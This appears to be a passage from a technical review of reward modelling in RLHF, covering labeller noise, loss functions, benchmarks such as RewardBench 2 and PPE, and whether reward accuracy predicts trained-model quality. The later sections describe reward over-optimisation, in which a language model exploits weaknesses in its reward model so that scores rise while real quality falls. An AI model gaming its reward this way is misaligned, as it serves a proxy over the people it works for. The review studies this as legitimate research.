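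They checked whether the filter singled out particular groups, and found that age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted inconsistency. This is evidence against demographic bias, but a filter can still remove most of the people who hold a particular view while leaving the mix of ages and political affiliations almost unchanged, because traits also explain little of the variation in people's harm ratings. Li and colleagues found that labellers' traits accounted for 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when they allowed traits to interact, while prompt content accounted for 27%. More educated, male and liberal labellers tended to give lower ratings, and people who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ones.

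Filters that compare labellers with each other, or with a model's predictions, are more likely to remove minorities. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 methods for predicting individual people's ratings on 46 collections of texts. The methods were less accurate for people who disagreed more with others, even though most were designed to model individuals. When disagreement was one standard deviation higher, squared error was higher by 2.5% of the squared rating range. On a 100-point scale, that would turn an error of 25 points into one of about 30. People who gave fewer ratings were not significantly harder to predict. The study didn't test reward models, and some of the people who disagreed may have been careless, but it suggests that being hard to predict is a poor reason to remove someone.

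Repeating items is fairer because it compares labellers only with themselves, so it doesn't penalise unusual but settled views. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 labelling project would cost $250. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per labeller, which is enough to catch random clicking but not to rank careful labellers. Someone whose true self-agreement is 75% will usually score between 56% and 94% on 20 repeats. A strict cut-off would therefore remove many labellers through bad luck, and would be hardest on those who judged the closest pairs.

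## Controlled experiments that vary the labels or the loss

Datasets differ in their prompts, responses and labellers, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of labelling errors. In a controlled experiment, researchers keep the prompts and responses fixed, change only the labels or only the loss, train a reward model on each version and give every model the same test. They also need to know which response in each test pair is better. Some use a benchmark that marks one response in each pair as correct. Others replace the labellers with a large existing reward model and treat its scores as the truth. They can then produce unlimited labels with any error rate, but the simulated labellers make only the kinds of mistake that the researchers programmed.

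### Replacing labels with random ones

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2, whose labels grade how much better one response is than the other, from −3 to +3. They replaced a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the grades with random ones, then tested each model on two public benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, where guessing gives about 50%.

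| Grades randomised | Preferences reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The second column is calculated. Three of the seven grades favour each response and one is a tie, so a random grade reverses a preference only three times in seven. Randomising a quarter of the grades therefore reverses far fewer preferences than flipping a quarter of the labels.

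Accuracy declines gradually as more grades are randomised. With 75% of grades randomised, only 64% of the labels that aren't ties favour the originally preferred response, yet the model still scores 72.2% on RewardBench. Random errors partly cancel out when a network learns from thousands of pairs, but RewardBench's pairs may also be easier than HelpSteer2's.

The drop at 25% is less certain. In a parallel test, the researchers moved grades up or down by one step, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. RewardBench accuracy was 80.8% when they moved three quarters of the grades and 84.6% when they moved all of them. The extra noise is very unlikely to have raised accuracy, so results probably vary by several points from run to run. The drop at 25%, from 84.3% to 80.4%, is about that size, and accuracy on RM-Bench didn't fall.

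Scores on single categories are even less reliable. The model trained entirely on random grades still scored 66.8% on RewardBench's reasoning questions and 44.1% on its hard chat questions. It had learned nothing about quality, but any network has arbitrary biases, perhaps towards longer answers, and these can happen to favour the correct responses in one category.

Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to ordinary reward models. The "clean" labels came from people who often disagreed, so the first row doesn't represent error-free data. The researchers also replaced the pairwise cross-entropy loss with an ordinal loss, which involves fitting cut-points on the gap between the two responses' scores. The probability of a grade such as "slightly better" is the chance that this gap plus random noise falls between two cut-points. A loss that handles grades differently might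 be more or less sensitive to random grades.

### Errors on the hardest pairs

Random labelling errors at the same rate on every pair slow learning but don't change which response most labels favour. But people make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, so the average error rate is a poor guide to how much the errors harm the reward model.

Suppose 20% of labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, identifying the better response in any pair takes about 2.8 times as many labels as it would without errors, because the number needed grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)² for an error rate ε. If instead half the pairs are easy and have no errors, while the other half are hard and have a 40% error rate, the average is still 20%. The easy pairs then need no extra labels, but the hard pairs need 25 times as many as they would without errors, which is nine times as many as when the errors are spread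 evenly.

How much errors on hard pairs matter depends on why the pairs are hard. If the two responses are almost equally good, choosing the wrong one does little harm. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that labellers will split on such pairs, and uses the split to estimate the difference in quality. If one response is much better but this is difficult to see, for example because the other is a long proof with one false step, the same error rate does real harm.

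A low average error rate can also hide pairs that most labellers get wrong, and more labels don't help on those pairs. If labellers get 70% of the pairs in one class wrong, and that class makes up a tenth of the data, it adds only 7 percentage points to the average.

Luo and colleagues give a bound on how quickly a reward model learns to pick the best response when preferences are more or less clear. Ignoring constants, the reward lost by picking the wrong response shrinks at least as fast as

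$$n^{-\gamma/(3-2\alpha)}$$

where n is the number of labelled pairs and γ depends on how smooth the true reward is and how many dimensions the input has. The parameter α is near 1 if the best response almost always wins clearly, and near 0 if nothing rules out close calls. With γ close to its maximum of ½, halving the bound takes about 4 times as many labels when preferences are clear and about 64 times as many when they are not. This is an upper bound, so real models may lose less from ambiguity, but it supports the view that ambiguous labels cost far more than their number suggests.

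### Estimating the noise in public datasets

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many labels in five public datasets are wrong. It uses Cleanlab, open-source software that flags a label when a trained classifier's predictions strongly contradict it.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
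| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The two high figures are not believable as error rates. If 39% of HH-RLHF's labels were random mistakes, no model could match more than 61% of the labels, but Meta's reward models matched more than 70%.

A more likely explanation is that the method evaluates each response on its own. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 examples in HH-RLHF, twice the number of pairs in its training set, so they probably gave each response its own label, "chosen" or "rejected". But whether a response was chosen also depends on the response it was paired with. If labellers never made mistakes and responses were paired at random, a response better than a share u of all responses would be chosen with probability u. The best possible guess from that response alone would be wrong with probability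 u or 1 − u, whichever is smaller. This averages 25% over all responses, so a quarter of the labels would look doubtful even if the dataset had no errors.

The low figures don't prove that the data is clean either, because a classifier can learn mistakes that labellers make consistently, and its predictions will then match the wrong labels.

To reduce the effect of wrong labels, Pan and colleagues propose SelectiveRM, which compares each label with the model's predictions for responses that have similar embeddings. A mismatch adds to the label's penalty, and training leaves out the labels with the highest penalties. If Cleanlab estimates that 20% of labels are wrong, the method keeps 80%. It chooses which labels to keep using partial optimal transport, which matches two sets of points with the lowest total penalty and can leave some points unmatched.

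They tested it on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, after turning the ratings into two classes and flipping 20% of the training labels. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the unaltered test labels that each model explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Best earlier method | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
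| SelectiveRM without similar responses | 0.279 | 0.450 | 0.751 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from leaving out labels that contradicted the model. Using similar responses added less. An earlier method for noisy labels was almost as good.

The experiment doesn't settle whether the method would help an ordinary reward model. It trains a small network on fixed embeddings to predict ratings of single responses, whereas developers usually train the whole network on pairs. The flip rates that Pan and colleagues list also depend only on a label's class, not on how hard the response is to judge, although they argue for the method on the grounds that real errors cluster on difficult cases. If similar responses are mislabelled in the same way, the method will treat the correct label as the outlier.

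### Which pairs to train on

Training only on pairs where labellers agree is one way to avoid doubtful labels. In OpenAI's summarisation data, 22 labellers judged two summaries of a post about a road trip and split 11 to 11. For two summaries of a post about dating a married man, all 22 chose the same one. Gooding and Mansoor tested whether pairs with high or low agreement are more useful for training in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

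The researchers drew four training sets of 2,000 pairs from these data: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a range of agreement levels and one chosen at random. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other pairs. The set with a range of agreement gave the highest accuracy, and the low-agreement set gave clearly the lowest. Agreement helps, but selecting only the pairs with the highest agreement removes subtle comparisons that the model also needs to learn.

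The result for low agreement is hardly surprising, since the label on an evenly split pair is close to a coin toss. The advantage of a range over random selection is less secure. With 1,267 test pairs and an accuracy of about 70%, the standard error is 1.3 points. Gooding and Mansoor also compared the scores with experts' marks for news summaries, and the best model from each set gave the following Kendall correlations:

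| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Random selection had the best average, 0.63, compared with 0.57 for both the range and the highest agreement. The range produced a model that was better at judging coherence and relevance but much worse at factual consistency. The choice of pairs affected both what the model learned and how accurate it was. A developer who cares mainly about false claims might prefer the pairs with the highest agreement.

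Sun and colleagues varied the quality gap between the two responses. They generated ten responses to each prompt and scored them with an existing reward model. One version of the data paired the best and worst responses, and another paired the two in the middle. Training on the middle pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model. The simulated labellers made more mistakes when scores were close, so these pairs had more labelling errors as well as a smaller quality difference to learn from.

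Comparing responses to different prompts largely solved the problem in their simulation, because it widened the gaps. This may not work with human labellers. A reward model can score a recipe and a legal explanation on one scale, but it isn't clear what a labeller would mean by calling one of them better. The scoring model was probably also trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, in which case the differences between its scores for different prompts have no firm basis in human judgment.

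Filtering also has to remove enough wrong labels to make up for the lost data. Suppose 20 of every 100 labels are wrong at random, and a filter discards 20 labels. If each label is worth (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the fraction of labels that are wrong, the filter breaks even only if about 7 of the 20 it discards are wrong. Discarding at random would remove 4 wrong labels on average. A filter that is somewhat better than chance can therefore leave the model worse off, which may be why filtering by confidence and by agreement didn't help OpenAI's summarisation model.

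Large-scale curation has been more successful. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) is a family of public reward models trained on about 26 million pairs, which its developers selected by combining human checks with labelling by language models. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, list the version built on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters at 93.1% on RewardBench and 66.5% on human votes from Chatbot Arena. Their own Bradley-Terry model, trained from a language model of the same family and size on about 20,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, reached 79.4% and 60.9%. The Skywork model learned from over a thousand times as many pairs, so the comparison isn't a controlled test of curation. It does suggest that careful selection is compatible with a very large and varied dataset, whereas Gooding and Mansoor's sets were so small that every pair they chose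 displaced another.

### Majority labels or vote shares

When several people have labelled a pair, developers can train on the majority's choice or use the vote share as a soft label. With the majority's choice, a three-to-two split gets the same label as a unanimous vote. Fang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models both ways on four datasets. The table gives their results for a language model with 1 billion parameters.

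| Training data | RewardBench, soft | RewardBench, majority | Human votes, soft | Human votes, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 58.6% | 55.6% | 56.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 73.5% | 57.3% | 57.4% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 64.8% | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 68.6% | 57.5% | 58.5% |

Neither majority labels nor soft labels consistently produce more accurate reward models. On human votes, the difference is never more than one point. On RewardBench, some differences are large, but which label does better varies with model size. On MultiPref, majority labels were 14 points ahead with 1 billion parameters and 4 points ahead with 3 billion, but soft labels were nearly 4 points ahead with 8 billion.

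Soft labels usually give better calibration than majority labels. The researchers measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. A model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref and tested on human votes scored 0.248 with soft labels and 0.288 with majority labels, which made its predictions so extreme that always predicting 50% would have been better. The exceptions include the 8-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2, which scored better on human votes with majority labels.

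These tests probably understate the difference between the two methods, because Fang and colleagues discarded evenly split pairs. For such a pair, a soft label of 50% would have pulled the two responses' scores together, while a majority label would have been arbitrary. The PersonalLLM votes used here also come from ten reward models rather than human labellers.

The calibration result matters most for reinforcement learning, which uses the size of score gaps. In best-of-N sampling, reward models trained on soft and majority labels from MultiPref selected responses of similar quality, as judged by a separate reward model. When Fang and colleagues used the two reward models in reinforcement learning, the language model trained with the majority-label reward soon deteriorated.

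Their main proposal is a model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response. Comparisons alone can't fix the scale of these numbers, since doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. The researchers therefore add two labels per response, recording whether its quality is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. With labels from the Skywork model, the 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref reached 82.1% accuracy on RewardBench, up from 71.7% with soft labels alone. But Skywork itself scores 93.1% on that benchmark, and the ordinary Bradley-Terry models in the comparison didn't receive its labels, so the gain may come from the extra information and have little to do with variance. On human votes, the added labels raised accuracy by only about one point for the models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

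### Changing the loss

Graded preferences allow a wider choice of losses. Afsharrad and colleagues compared several on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, starting from three different language models. The averages over the six combinations are:

| Loss | Use of the grade | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | A stronger preference requires a larger score gap | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Scaled | A stronger preference counts up to three times | 76.8% | 62.0% |
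| Soft label | A stronger preference has a target closer to 100% | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Ordinal, symmetric | Cut-points are the same for both responses | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Ordinal, asymmetric | Cut-points can differ between responses | 75.1% | 60.1% |

The symmetric ordinal loss did best on both benchmarks, but the ranking of the other losses isn't stable. On HelpSteer2, the soft-label loss gave the best RewardBench result for one language model (80.7%) and the worst for another (72.2%). The asymmetric ordinal loss was 3.4 points less accurate than the symmetric one, even though it can reproduce anything the symmetric one does and its extra freedom should do little harm. Differences of this size may be due as much to chance variation in training as to the losses themselves.

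Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the ordinal loss makes errors 87% less severe than the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Among the pairs each model got wrong on RewardBench, the average score gap was 0.50 for the ordinal model and 3.83 for the Bradley-Terry model. This comparison ignores the scale of the scores. The ordinal loss includes a penalty that keeps its cut-points small, which tends to keep the score gaps small too. Dividing all of the Bradley-Terry model's scores by eight would shrink its gaps by about as much without changing any rankings. A fair comparison would divide each model's average gap on the pairs it got wrong by its typical gap on the pairs it got right. The number of errors doesn't depend on scale, and the ordinal model made fewer, 282 against 433.

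Developers can also train a reward model on ratings of single responses instead of comparisons. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected comparisons for responses that already had ratings, so that the two approaches could be tested on matched data. Neither had a decisive advantage. Their best model was trained first on ratings and then on comparisons with the scaled pairwise loss, and it scored 94.1% on RewardBench. Ratings and comparisons of the same responses therefore seem to contain partly different information.

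Sun and colleagues ran the largest experiment on losses, comparing the pairwise loss with their single-response classifiers. Their 12,000 runs covered six language models, two sets of prompts, several error rates and 5,000 to 40,000 labels. They tested each reward model by having it pick the best of 500 responses and checking the choice with the model that had supplied the labels.

The pairwise loss did better than the classifiers when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. As the error rate rose towards 38%, the classifiers' performance fell less and they overtook the pairwise loss. The classifiers also did better at every dataset size when the researchers held the labellers' reliability at a moderate level.

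The simulated labellers chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with the true scores multiplied by a constant that set the error rate. The pairwise loss assumes the same formula, yet it did worse than the classifiers when labels were noisy. A wrong assumption about preferences can't explain this, so the likely cause is how the methods behave with limited data. Sun and colleagues trained small networks and decision trees on fixed embeddings, and a large network with all its weights trained may overfit differently. The natural next test would use labels from real people with 20% to 40% disagreement, the range where classifiers did better in the simulation.

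### More pairs or more labels per pair

None of these experiments keeps the total number of labels fixed while changing how many go to each pair. Gooding and Mansoor fixed the number of pairs, and Sun and colleagues gave every pair one label. Calculation and older data still point fairly clearly towards using labels to cover more pairs for training, rather than collecting more labels per pair.

A second label on an old pair usually teaches the model less than a label on a new pair, and it costs about as much because the new labeller has to read the prompt and both responses. Suppose a network can't distinguish between the pairs in some group, and labellers prefer one kind of response 90% of the time in half the pairs and 60% in the other half. The network needs to learn the average, 75%. With one label on each of 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the estimate is 1.4 points. With five labels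 on each of 200 pairs, it is 1.7 points, about the same as with single labels on 680 pairs. Repeated labels measure each pair more precisely, but with fewer pairs, the estimate depends more on which ones were chosen.

Reducing the votes to a majority label wastes more. In OpenAI's summarisation project, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the researchers' judgment counts as correct and errors are random, the value of a label that is right with probability a is proportional to (2a − 1)². The majority label is then worth 1.5 single labels but takes three to produce. If the three labellers had made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been right 81% of the time. The actual figure was lower because labellers tend to make the same mistake on the same pair, which extra labels can't correct.

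Spending the same money on single labels would therefore provide about twice as much evidence. In that project, doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 points, so single labels should have made it roughly one point more accurate. This estimate is rough, but even with fully independent errors, a majority vote of three labels never provides more evidence than 2.25 single labels.

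When new pairs are scarce, as they may be if the prompts come from a small group of specialists, extra labels on existing pairs are the only way to get more evidence. Training on every vote keeps more of that evidence than training on the majority vote. Training a model to predict how much people disagree also requires some pairs with several labels, because a single label doesn't show how much opinions on that pair vary.

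Repeated labels are most needed in test sets. One label per test pair is enough to compare two reward models, but measuring how close either is to the accuracy ceiling takes at least four. Labelling a few hundred test pairs this way would use only a few per cent of a budget of 50,000 labels, leaving the rest for new training pairs with one label each.

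## Benchmarks, and what accuracy predicts about the trained model

To compare their reward model with others or choose an existing one, developers usually rely on public benchmarks. These differ in what they count as the right answer, and only some measure agreement with people. A high score doesn't guarantee that training with the reward model will produce a good language model.

### How public tests set the right answer

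Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a 2024 benchmark by Frick and colleagues, has two parts that measure different things. The first contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, in which 6,120 people chose between responses from 20 language models. The voters wrote the prompts themselves, so they knew what they wanted from an answer.

The second part tests correctness. It has 2,555 prompts from five existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and following instructions. Each prompt comes with 32 responses, all from the same language model, and a program checks which are correct. The researchers dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were right. They measured accuracy on five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect response. Recognising which model wrote a response doesn't help, because both responses in a pair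 come from the same model. Favouring long responses doesn't help either, since a baseline that scores responses by their length was right on 46% of pairs overall and 31% of programming pairs.

*RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and the method of deciding which response is right depends on the domain.

| Domain | Prompts | How the researchers decided what was right |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree on whether a response was accurate |
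| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked constraints such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | They took the majority answer, then checked it by hand |
| Safety | 450 | A language model applied written rules about when to refuse |
| Focus | 495 | They produced the wrong responses from a slightly altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | They checked the answers by hand |

None of these domains uses the choices of ordinary labellers. In factuality and safety, which make up half the prompts, a reward model is partly tested on its agreement with other language models, so it loses points for disagreeing with those models even when they are wrong.

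A reward model can do well on one target and badly on another. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) lists scores for many models on *RewardBench 2* and PPE's human votes. QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 76.7% on *RewardBench 2*, close to the best result when that benchmark came out in June 2025, but only 52.3% on PPE's human votes, barely above chance. Starling-RM-34B scored lower on *RewardBench 2* (45.5%) but higher on PPE's human votes (62.8%). A fault in the test set-up might explain a figure as low as 52.3%, but in general a benchmark's target should match the reward model's intended use.

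### Why these scores are not comparable with agreement rates

Comparing a benchmark score with the 73% agreement rate between InstructGPT's labellers doesn't show whether a reward model has reached human level. The reason is different for each benchmark.

PPE has only one vote per pair, so nobody can measure how often its voters agree and use that to estimate the accuracy ceiling. The models' accuracy scores can give only a lower limit. *Diffusion Reward Models* lists Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B at 70.6%. Unless some of the test votes leaked into that model's training data, the ceiling is at least about 70%, and it could be much higher.

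On the correctness part, disagreement between people doesn't limit accuracy, because a program sets the labels. The same Skywork model scored 75.1% there, which means it rated a wrong answer above a right one about a quarter of the time. On a question of taste, 75% might be close to the highest achievable score.

A reward model that picks the right response out of four for 84% of prompts on *RewardBench 2* correctly orders between 84% and 95% of the pairs made up of the right response and one of the three wrong ones. The figure is 84% if all three wrong responses outscore the right one whenever the model fails, and 95% if only one does.

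### The leading scores in late 2026

Neither ordinary reward models nor language models acting as judges have a clear lead. The most direct comparison is in *Skill-RM* (2026), which gives a judging language model written instructions for evaluating different kinds of response. Besides *RewardBench 2*, the paper uses RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can spot subtle errors regardless of style, and JudgeBench, which contains difficult pairs in which one response is objectively better.

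| | Type | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Single score | 84.1% | 92.8% | 80.0% |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B | Judge | 85.0% | 91.5% | 82.1% |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-122B | Judge | 82.9% | 84.2% | 85.2% |

The 0.9-point difference on *RewardBench 2* could easily be due to chance. The benchmark gives all six domains equal weight, although the smallest has only 102 prompts, so a score near 84% has a standard error of about one point. On RM-Bench, a version of the Skywork model trained on 40 million pairs scores higher still, at 96.0%, according to *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

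Judging models may be more accurate than reward models on correctness. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports that three recent judging models, Kimi-K3, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen 3.6-27B, were right on 79% to 81% of pairs from the correctness part of PPE, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right on only 63%. Skywork's 75.1% may not have been measured on exactly the same pairs. On human votes, Skywork's 70.6% is higher than the 68.6% that a combination of several judges reached in 2024.

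These comparisons leave out the most capable closed language models of late 2026, so a better judge may already exist. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling*, a database with results for 188 models on *RewardBench 2*, lists the benchmark as not saturated, meaning that scores still have room to improve. Ordinary reward models need less compute than judges. The Skywork model has 8 billion parameters and produces a score in one run, whereas a judge usually has to write out its reasoning.

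### Does a more accurate reward model train a better language model?

Frick and colleagues tested this with nine reward models. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and had each reward model score them. For each prompt, they paired the reward model's highest-scoring response, as the preferred one, with a randomly chosen response, as the rejected one. They then trained a copy of the language model on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model to favour the preferred responses without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models' responses.

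The choice of reward model affected how well the trained language model scored. The best trained model earned an Arena score of 1216, compared with 1178 for the original, so it would win about 55% of votes between the two. Four of the nine reward models produced a language model that scored slightly below the original. A reward model's size was a poor guide to the resulting score. InternLM2's reward model with 7 billion parameters led to a score of 1204 and its 20-billion version to 1173, while the largest reward model, with 340 billion, led to the lowest score.

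Pairwise accuracy on the human votes predicted these results better than any other measure, with a correlation of about 0.77. Kendall's tau, used to measure how well a reward model ranked whole language models, had almost no correlation with the results, and scores on the original RewardBench had a negative correlation. The correlation for accuracy rose slightly, to 0.80, when the researchers judged each reward model by its weakest categories of prompt. They suggest that a language model can exploit any weakness in the reward model during training, even if the reward model does well on average.

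Nine models are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and even that range is too optimistic, because the researchers picked the best of many measures after seeing the results. The test also favours accuracy on Arena votes, since the final judges were Arena visitors and most of the training prompts came from the same website.

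*RewardBench 2* reports a stronger correlation for best-of-N sampling. When 113 reward models chose among 16 responses per prompt, on prompts from seven other tests, their benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. The models ranged from weak to strong, which makes a high correlation easier to get, so this result doesn't show that the benchmark can identify the better of two strong models.

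In reinforcement learning, by contrast, extra accuracy made little difference above a fairly low threshold. The developers used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model that averaged 54.1 on a set of nine tests before this training. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8% to 68.5% all raised that average to roughly 60.

It mattered more whether the reward model and the language model started from the same earlier model. Some reward models with top benchmark scores started from Llama Instruct, a relative of Tulu with different later training, and often failed to improve the Tulu model at all. Results were also worse when the reward model had been trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in reinforcement learning. The developers therefore recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own language model instead of downloading the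 reward model. They don't establish why a shared starting model matters so much.

### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Part of the explanation may be that a reward model can separate the responses in a benchmark clearly but give almost equal scores to the responses that a particular language model writes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures this with the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores across a language model's own responses y to a prompt x:

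$$\text{reward variance} = \mathbb{E}_y\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))^2\big]$$

Here r̄(x) is the average score for that prompt. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power of −1/3, a bound that doesn't include accuracy. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum training time is ten times longer, and the actual time may be longer still.

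For a small example, suppose a language model writes a good, a middling and a poor response to a prompt equally often. Each training step multiplies a response's probability by e to the power of its score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. Three reward models score the responses as follows:

| | True quality | Right order, tiny gaps | Wrong at the bottom | Wrong at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
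| Good response | 1 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Middling response | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Poor response | 0 | 0.49 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Pairwise accuracy | – | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Average quality after one step | – | 0.503 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Average quality in the long run | – | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Average quality starts at 0.5. The perfectly accurate model barely changes it in one step, and takes 230 steps to make the good response 90% likely. The model that is wrong at the bottom of the order takes only four. The third model raises quality to a peak of about 0.66 after three steps, but further training makes the middling response more likely and quality falls back to 0.5. The spread of the scores can therefore matter more than their order in a short training run, while a mistake at the top of the order does more harm in a long one.

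Multiplying the first model's scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example. In practice it would also magnify any random errors in the scores and make the penalty for drifting from the original language model relatively weaker. The paper leaves open how best to increase the variance.

The researchers also tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, treating an existing reward model's scores as the true quality. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses from Pythia and other language models. A sixth ranked responses in the true order, but its scores were squeezed together. The researchers put all six on a common overall scale, and the table shows four.

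| | Only Pythia's responses | Half and half | Only other models' responses | True order, squeezed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy on Pythia's responses | 66.0% | 64.0% | 58.7% | 100% |
| Accuracy on other models' responses | 63.0% | 75.8% | 76.2% | 100% |

The squeezed model improved true quality more slowly than the less accurate ones. After one pass over the prompts, the increase in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's responses. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, for an average of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation for accuracy doesn't suggest that accuracy is harmful, because it depends heavily on the squeezed model, which the researchers built to show that a more accurate model can improve quality more slowly.

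In the last two rows, the third reward model beats the first by 13 points on responses from other language models, which are what a public benchmark contains, but is 7 points worse on the responses it would have to score during Pythia's training. The paper also found that reward models with this profile worked poorly for training, and that using them for too long tended to reduce true quality.

Best-of-N sampling is an exception because it uses only the order of the scores. This fits *RewardBench 2*, which found that accuracy predicted performance with best-of-N sampling much better than performance after reinforcement learning.

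### Better judges, worse teachers

A language model used as a judge can also be accurate without providing a good training signal. *RRC* (2026) trained a judge and an ordinary reward model on the same labelled pairs, starting from the same language model. The judge was much better at ranking responses, but its advantage was only marginal when the researchers turned its preferences into scores for reinforcement learning.

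*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason in text before choosing between two stories with judges that answer immediately. The researchers trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to imitate a 32-billion-parameter judge, which had learned from votes on Reddit stories. At every size, the judges that reasoned first matched the large judge's choices more often.

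The researchers then used the smaller judges to train language models on new pairs of the models' own stories, and had the large judge rate the results. The judges that answered immediately produced the better language model in seven of eight matched comparisons. With 4-billion-parameter models, the best rating was 961 using the judge that answered immediately, compared with 803 using the judge that reasoned. By the end of training, the language model trained with the reasoning judge had fallen to 501, below the 542 achieved using an untrained reasoning judge. Partly trained reasoning judges sometimes produced better results than fully trained ones, despite being less accurate.

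These results don't prove that reasoning is harmful, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and either difference could be the cause. The large judge that rated the stories also answers immediately, so it may share quirks with the smaller judges that do the same. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

### Over-optimisation

For its 2020 summarisation project, OpenAI trained several language models against one reward model, with penalties of different strengths for drifting from the starting model. Labellers then compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but with more, labellers liked them less even though the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with labellers' preferences.

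Some gap between score and quality is inevitable, because selecting the highest-scoring responses also selects for errors in their favour. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. Choosing the top score from a large set then raises quality by only half as much as it raises the score. But quality still rises, so random errors of this kind can't explain why it eventually falls.

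The decline occurs because the language model starts producing responses unlike the labelled ones. The labels constrain the scores only for the kinds of text that labellers saw. If longer summaries in the labelled data were usually better, a reward model may learn to score longer summaries higher without learning the length at which they stop improving. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards lengths that no labeller ever judged, where the score keeps rising without any gain in quality. A held-out test can't detect this, because its pairs come from the same range of text as the training data.

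### How far the labels can take a language model

More labels should allow more optimisation before quality suffers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the benefit. They assume that true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, that each response is relevant to a prompt with probability p, and that labellers have made M comparisons. The average gain in quality is then at most

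$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

K is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained language model has moved from the original. For best-of-N sampling, it is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 when N is 16.

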